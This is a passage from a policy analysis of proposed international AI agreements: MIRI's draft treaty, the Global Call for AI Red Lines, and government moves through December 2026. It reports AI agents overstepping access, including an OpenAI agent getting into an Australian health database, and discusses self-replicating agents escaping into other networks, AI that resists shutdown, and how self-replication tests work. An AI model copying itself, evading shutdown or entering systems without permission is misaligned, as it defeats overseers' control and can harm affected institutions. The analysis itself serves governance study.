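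The case for starting with two countries is therefore that they could gain enough time to bring in the others. The book's draft had a 15-member council that included the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and took most decisions by majority. In the later agreement, the United States and China govern by consensus, although they could admit more members. This makes the agreement more attractive to the two governments whose participation matters most, because nobody could outvote them.

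It also weakens enforcement against them. The council must agree by consensus to any challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected secret site. China and the United States could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory. Under the book's draft, a majority could have approved them. Each government would still have its own intelligence agencies and whistleblower reports, but these might raise suspicions without resolving them.

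States outside the agreement would have trouble obtaining AI chips or the machines that make them, because parties would normally refuse to sell to them. They could still rent monitored chips in member states unless the parties decided to forbid that too. The restriction would also give them a reason to join, since members would have supervised access to the hardware. MIRI would add sanctions and visa bans where necessary.

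As a last resort, the draft authorises cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes to stop a state or group from developing superintelligence. Any party could act on credible evidence, normally after trying other measures, and the council would review the action afterwards. Parties would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but a country outside the agreement would not have made that promise and might consider the strike an act of war. MIRI cites the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, and threats of force would be far less credible against a state that did.

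A state would have to give 12 months' notice to leave the agreement. During that time it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms might be enough to deter a small country from leaving. If the United States or China left, the other would be the main enforcer. MIRI mentions stronger options that it left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's data centres.

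The 15 articles include no rule for how many states, or which ones, must ratify the agreement before it enters into force, although the 120-day deadline for registering chips runs from that date. In practice, at least the United States and China would have to ratify, since the council and the approval of training runs both depend on them. A real treaty would need an explicit rule, as Miotti's has.

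### Objections and the path to adoption

*Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025) objects to the power that the 2025 paper on technical requirements would give governments. It calls the plan "unsettlingly authoritarian" and warns that chip surveillance, remote shutdown and centralised data centres would create new opportunities for abuse. MIRI accepts that governments could misuse such measures, but thinks the current course is worse because an aligned superintelligence might give enormous power to between one and ten people. That reply assumes somebody solves alignment, which MIRI thinks is unlikely to happen in time. Its better argument is that extinction would be worse than the abuses the critic fears. People who think extinction is improbable have much less reason to accept the risk of abuse, and the draft agreement leaves most domestic safeguards for later.

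The agreement also relies on national agencies to enforce the research ban. *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that Chinese regulators often serve political or industry interests, citing the financial regulator that halted Ant Group's share offering in 2020 after pressure from central authorities. An AI regulator that yielded to similar pressure might overlook a project that Beijing wanted. American inspectors could watch declared data centres, but a small research group would be harder to find.

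A halt also requires political will, and MIRI wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to one. But MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement says that support for a policy can appear suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. That is a good reason to have a text ready, but the timing of any such support is unknown, and each year of delay would make the draft's limits less effective.

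MIRI also describes a possible route to a full agreement in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips. Next they would set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most important systems and notify each other of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test verification before the full agreement took effect.

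Until that last step, companies could keep training larger models, so the route involves much of the waiting that MIRI argues against. The book's draft doesn't recommend beginning with steps that only keep open the option of a later halt, on the grounds that the danger is unlikely to become much clearer before it is too late. It adds that MIRI's governance team is working on proposals for governments that prefer to start that way.

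## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and the response of governments

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a short demand for which its organisers collected influential supporters. It leaves governments to work out the limits, whereas MIRI wrote a detailed agreement that no government had asked for.

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA); the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley; and The Future Society, a nonprofit that advises governments on AI. Their launch statement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations as signatories. By July 2026, the Call's website listed more than 300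 people and 90 organisations. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese AI company Z.ai, so the Call has some support inside the industry in both leading AI countries. The heads of state on the list have all left office, so they can no longer commit their countries to an agreement.

The signatories want governments to agree internationally, by the end of 2026, on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI to prohibit everywhere. They want these red lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". When the call was published, the deadline was 15 months away. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the organisers cite as a precedent, took four years just to get from signing to entry into force.

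The organisers' own timetable ends in December 2026 with either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing states to launch them. The organisers were therefore planning for talks to begin at about the time when the signatories had called for working rules to be in place.

### Prohibited uses and prohibited behaviours

The Call contains no list of red lines. The organisers offer examples but do not campaign for any of them, because they think scientists and diplomats should settle the definitions together. The organisers divide the examples into human uses of AI and behaviours of the AI systems themselves.

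| Example | Category | Prohibition | Needs a capability test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Use | Letting AI make launch decisions | No |
| Autonomous weapons | Use | Killing without meaningful human control | No |
| Surveillance | Use | Mass surveillance and social scoring | No |
| Impersonation | Use | AI that poses as a human | No |
| Children's safety | Use | Sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of minors | No |
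| Persuasion | Use | Mass manipulation by AI more persuasive than human experts | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Behaviour | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Yes |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Deploying AI that helps people develop them | Yes |
| Self-replication | Behaviour | Developing or deploying AI able to copy or greatly improve itself without permission | Yes |
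| Termination | Behaviour | Developing AI that people cannot shut down at once after losing control | Partly |

The division between limits on use and limits on behaviour is loose. The rule on persuasion counts as a limit on use, but it applies only to systems that outperform human experts, so somebody would have to measure a system's performance to apply it. The cyberattack rule, which counts as a limit on behaviour, restricts a company's decision to release a system.

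Only the examples on self-replication and termination cover AI development, and this limit matters more for a treaty meant to stop development. Under the other eight, a company could keep training more capable models as long as nobody released them or used them in the prohibited way.

To check the rule on nuclear command, inspectors would have to examine a country's launch procedure, including what software advises the commanders and which steps require a person's permission. They would learn very little from testing an AI model, because even a simple program would break the rule if it could fire the missiles. No nuclear power is likely to show foreign inspectors this procedure. The US and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, but each has to trust the other to comply. Both may still keep the promise, since a government has its own reasons not to let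 a machine start a nuclear war.

Evidence on self-replication would come from testing the model. Testers could put it on an isolated network and see whether it can break into another computer, copy its own files there, start the copy and keep it running. This red line is a capability threshold and, as is usual with such thresholds, a failed attempt does not prove that the model lacks the capability.

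The wording also leaves some doubt about whether the rule covers every system that *can* copy itself without permission or only those that *would*. An AI agent that manages servers can probably copy its own files, so the broad reading might ban a lot of useful software. The narrow reading requires an estimate of how often a system that can copy itself would do so without permission. By the rule of three, even 3,000 trials without an attempt would be consistent with a rate as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a company running a million such agents a day could see a thousand attempts daily.

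### Definitions and enforcement

One objection to the Call is that it is too vague. Governments can all support red lines while meaning different things by them and without having agreed to give anything up. In 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but it is not binding.

The organisers reply that experts and diplomats have to work out the details in talks, and that these talks are converging. They held six workshops in five countries, and the same six concerns came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is mildly encouraging, but a developer can't tell from a list of concerns which test result means it has to stop.

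A post on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, suggests how to turn a concern into a rule. Policymakers would describe one case that is clearly acceptable and another that is clearly not, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. Self-replication is a good candidate for a rule because it involves identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is harder, since a system might request more computing power only to finish the task its user gave it.

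Once the rule was clear, developers would have to prove in advance that their systems would not break it. The post concedes that for many current language models they "probably" could not, because nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough and users keep finding ways around the safeguards. Applied strictly, such a rule would keep these models off the market until somebody found a safer way to build them. The two examples that cover development could even stop companies from building them. The request sounds milder than MIRI's but could turn out stricter, because MIRI would leave existing models in use. Governments therefore have good reason to want the definitions before they commit.

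The organisers propose enforcing the red lines through a treaty, national regulators that would license and audit advanced systems, and an international inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors can weigh and count nuclear material, but AI inspectors would mostly have to judge how a system might behave, so they would probably find it harder to reach a result that every government accepted.

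In September 2026, CeSIA and The Future Society published the more specific *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) with AI Safety Connect, a group that organises meetings on AI safety. The statement calls for limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself, until this can be done safely. The Existential Risk Observatory also signed it.

AI companies already set thresholds for this danger, but they also measure and judge the results themselves. The signatories want governments to turn these thresholds into a common one that independent bodies would verify. This answers much of the objection about vagueness, although governments would still have to choose the level. They might have to do so soon, because if METR's suspicion about Anthropic's models is right, a strict limit could apply to systems that companies are using now.

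### What governments had done by December 2026

Newswav's *UN leaders are concerned about AI's potential harms* describes two new United Nations bodies for AI. The General Assembly decided in 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts, which reports every year to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first full Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027. The organisers of the Call had hoped that the panel would publish a brief on red lines and that the Dialogue would define some. The panel's briefs this autumn dealt with misaligned AI agents and with helping poorer countries test AI. The Dialogue did bring more countries into the discussion. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a discussion about AI before.

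In the UN General Assembly's main debate in September, national delegations mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

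Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wrote to governments and AI companies on 14 September. The Jamaica Observer's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reports that he warned of "irreversible change" and urged them to act quickly. According to AI Safety Connect, he also asked companies to limit recursive self-improvement. Such a limit would be a red line on behaviour in the Call's terms, because the Call's example of self-replication covers systems that greatly improve themselves.

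A week later the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, had signed it by the first day. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents.

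In November, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration in Paris. The text, which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits them to work on common methods for evaluating advanced models and on warning each other of serious incidents. Developers also promise to have ways of shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. Any halt would need such mechanisms, but the signatories did not say when a company would have to use them. CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

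Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he told the Security Council the next day that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so others will have to pursue the plan.

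By early December 2026, no agreement had met the Call's demand. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal, the Paris declaration and Guterres's proposal all lack a specific red line and a means of enforcing one. Governments had not reached the organisers' softer target either. In late November, Guterres was still asking them to begin discussions. Even if they keep to his schedule, the framework will come almost 11 months after the Call's deadline.

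### The American and Chinese positions

The US government opposes international control of AI. In the week of the Call's launch, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the US rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A year later he warned the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions in Paris, but the US did not sign the declaration. The organisers of the Call count Vice President JD Vance among the leaders who have spoken in favour of binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with this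 record.

Some of the pressure to change course comes from within the American industry. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building better AI. The letter asks for the means to slow down but does not say when anyone should use them. This is a smaller request than a treaty, and it comes from people whose employers would bear much of the burden. Kratsios gave no sign in his speech to the Security Council eight weeks later that the letter had softened the government's opposition to global rules.

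China is more supportive of international rules, at least in its public statements. President Xi Jinping has said that AI must develop under human control, and the Call's organisers cite Premier Li Qiang as another supporter of binding guardrails. The Center on International Cooperation describes the American and Chinese speeches in the Security Council as opposite positions. However, China was not among the first to sign the Finnish and Norwegian appeal or the Paris declaration.

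The Chinese government already requires companies to show that their generative AI won't produce prohibited content on sensitive topics, so it can evidently put the burden of proof on developers when it wants to. It is unclear whether it would let foreign inspectors check the proof.

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails at a summit earlier in 2026, and in September they met for three days in Washington. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Because the new term refers to the whole technology, this isn't an agreement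 about AI that surpasses humans.

If an American company's agents escaped into Chinese networks, Washington could use the channel to explain that it was an accident before Beijing treated it as an attack. MIRI's staged route to a treaty includes this kind of secure communication early on. But the summit produced no promise to stop any type of development, share test results or admit inspectors. It does suggest that the Trump administration objects mainly to global institutions and might accept a limited deal with China.

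### A coalition without the United States or China

The Call's organisers think a "coalition of the willing" could begin without every state, perhaps with countries that already cooperate on AI through the G7. Without the US, the effect of a red line would depend on where the harm arises. A ban on AI that poses as a human could work fairly well, because American companies would have to obey it to sell their products in the member states and might find it simpler to follow the same rule everywhere. A ban on self-replicating AI would be much less effective, because a company could develop such a system in the US and never sell it abroad. If the system escaped, it could spread to computers in any country.

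The organisers cite the Mine Ban Treaty and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which smaller powers and campaigners achieved although the largest military powers refused to join. These are doubtful models for AI. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban, and Finland, Estonia and Latvia have left the Mine Ban Treaty because they feel threatened by Russia, which never joined it. All three signed the new appeal on AI, but they might reconsider a ban on powerful AI for the same reason if a hostile neighbour went ahead and developed it.

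That appeal is the most developed attempt by governments to start without the two leading powers. By 24 September, AI Safety Connect counted more than 27 heads of state and government supporting it. In its most ambitious passage, the signatories ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help with verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This resembles a conditional treaty, except that crossing a threshold would trigger a meeting rather than a duty to stop. The signatories have not said what the thresholds would be, who would decide that a model had crossed one, or what the states would then have to do.

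If a new American model crossed a threshold, the members could meet and close their markets to it. French President Emmanuel Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris declaration in return for market access, and the European Commission can already restrict access to models under the AI Act. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants buyers to be able to cut off a model in an emergency, as a condition of sale. Such rules would give companies a financial reason to cooperate, but would have little effect on a model that a company used only to speed up its own research, which is where recursive self-improvement would probably begin. The members might not learn that such a model existed, since they could not force an American company to report its test results.

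The coalition could apply stronger pressure by withholding new chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and the specialised mirrors in them come from the German company that Barten mentions. The Dutch and German governments both signed the appeal. Withholding new machines could slow the growth of chip production, though existing factories would keep running for some time. It would also hurt the coalition's members badly, because they need the same chips and the US could retaliate. Nothing in the appeal suggests that they are considering it.

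An easier first step would be for the members to agree on definitions and test models that companies have already released, which requires nobody's permission. If testers in Singapore, Germany and Kenya all found the same dangerous ability, the US and China would find it harder to dismiss the result as a rival's propaganda. But companies often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, and the coalition couldn't test those models until their release.
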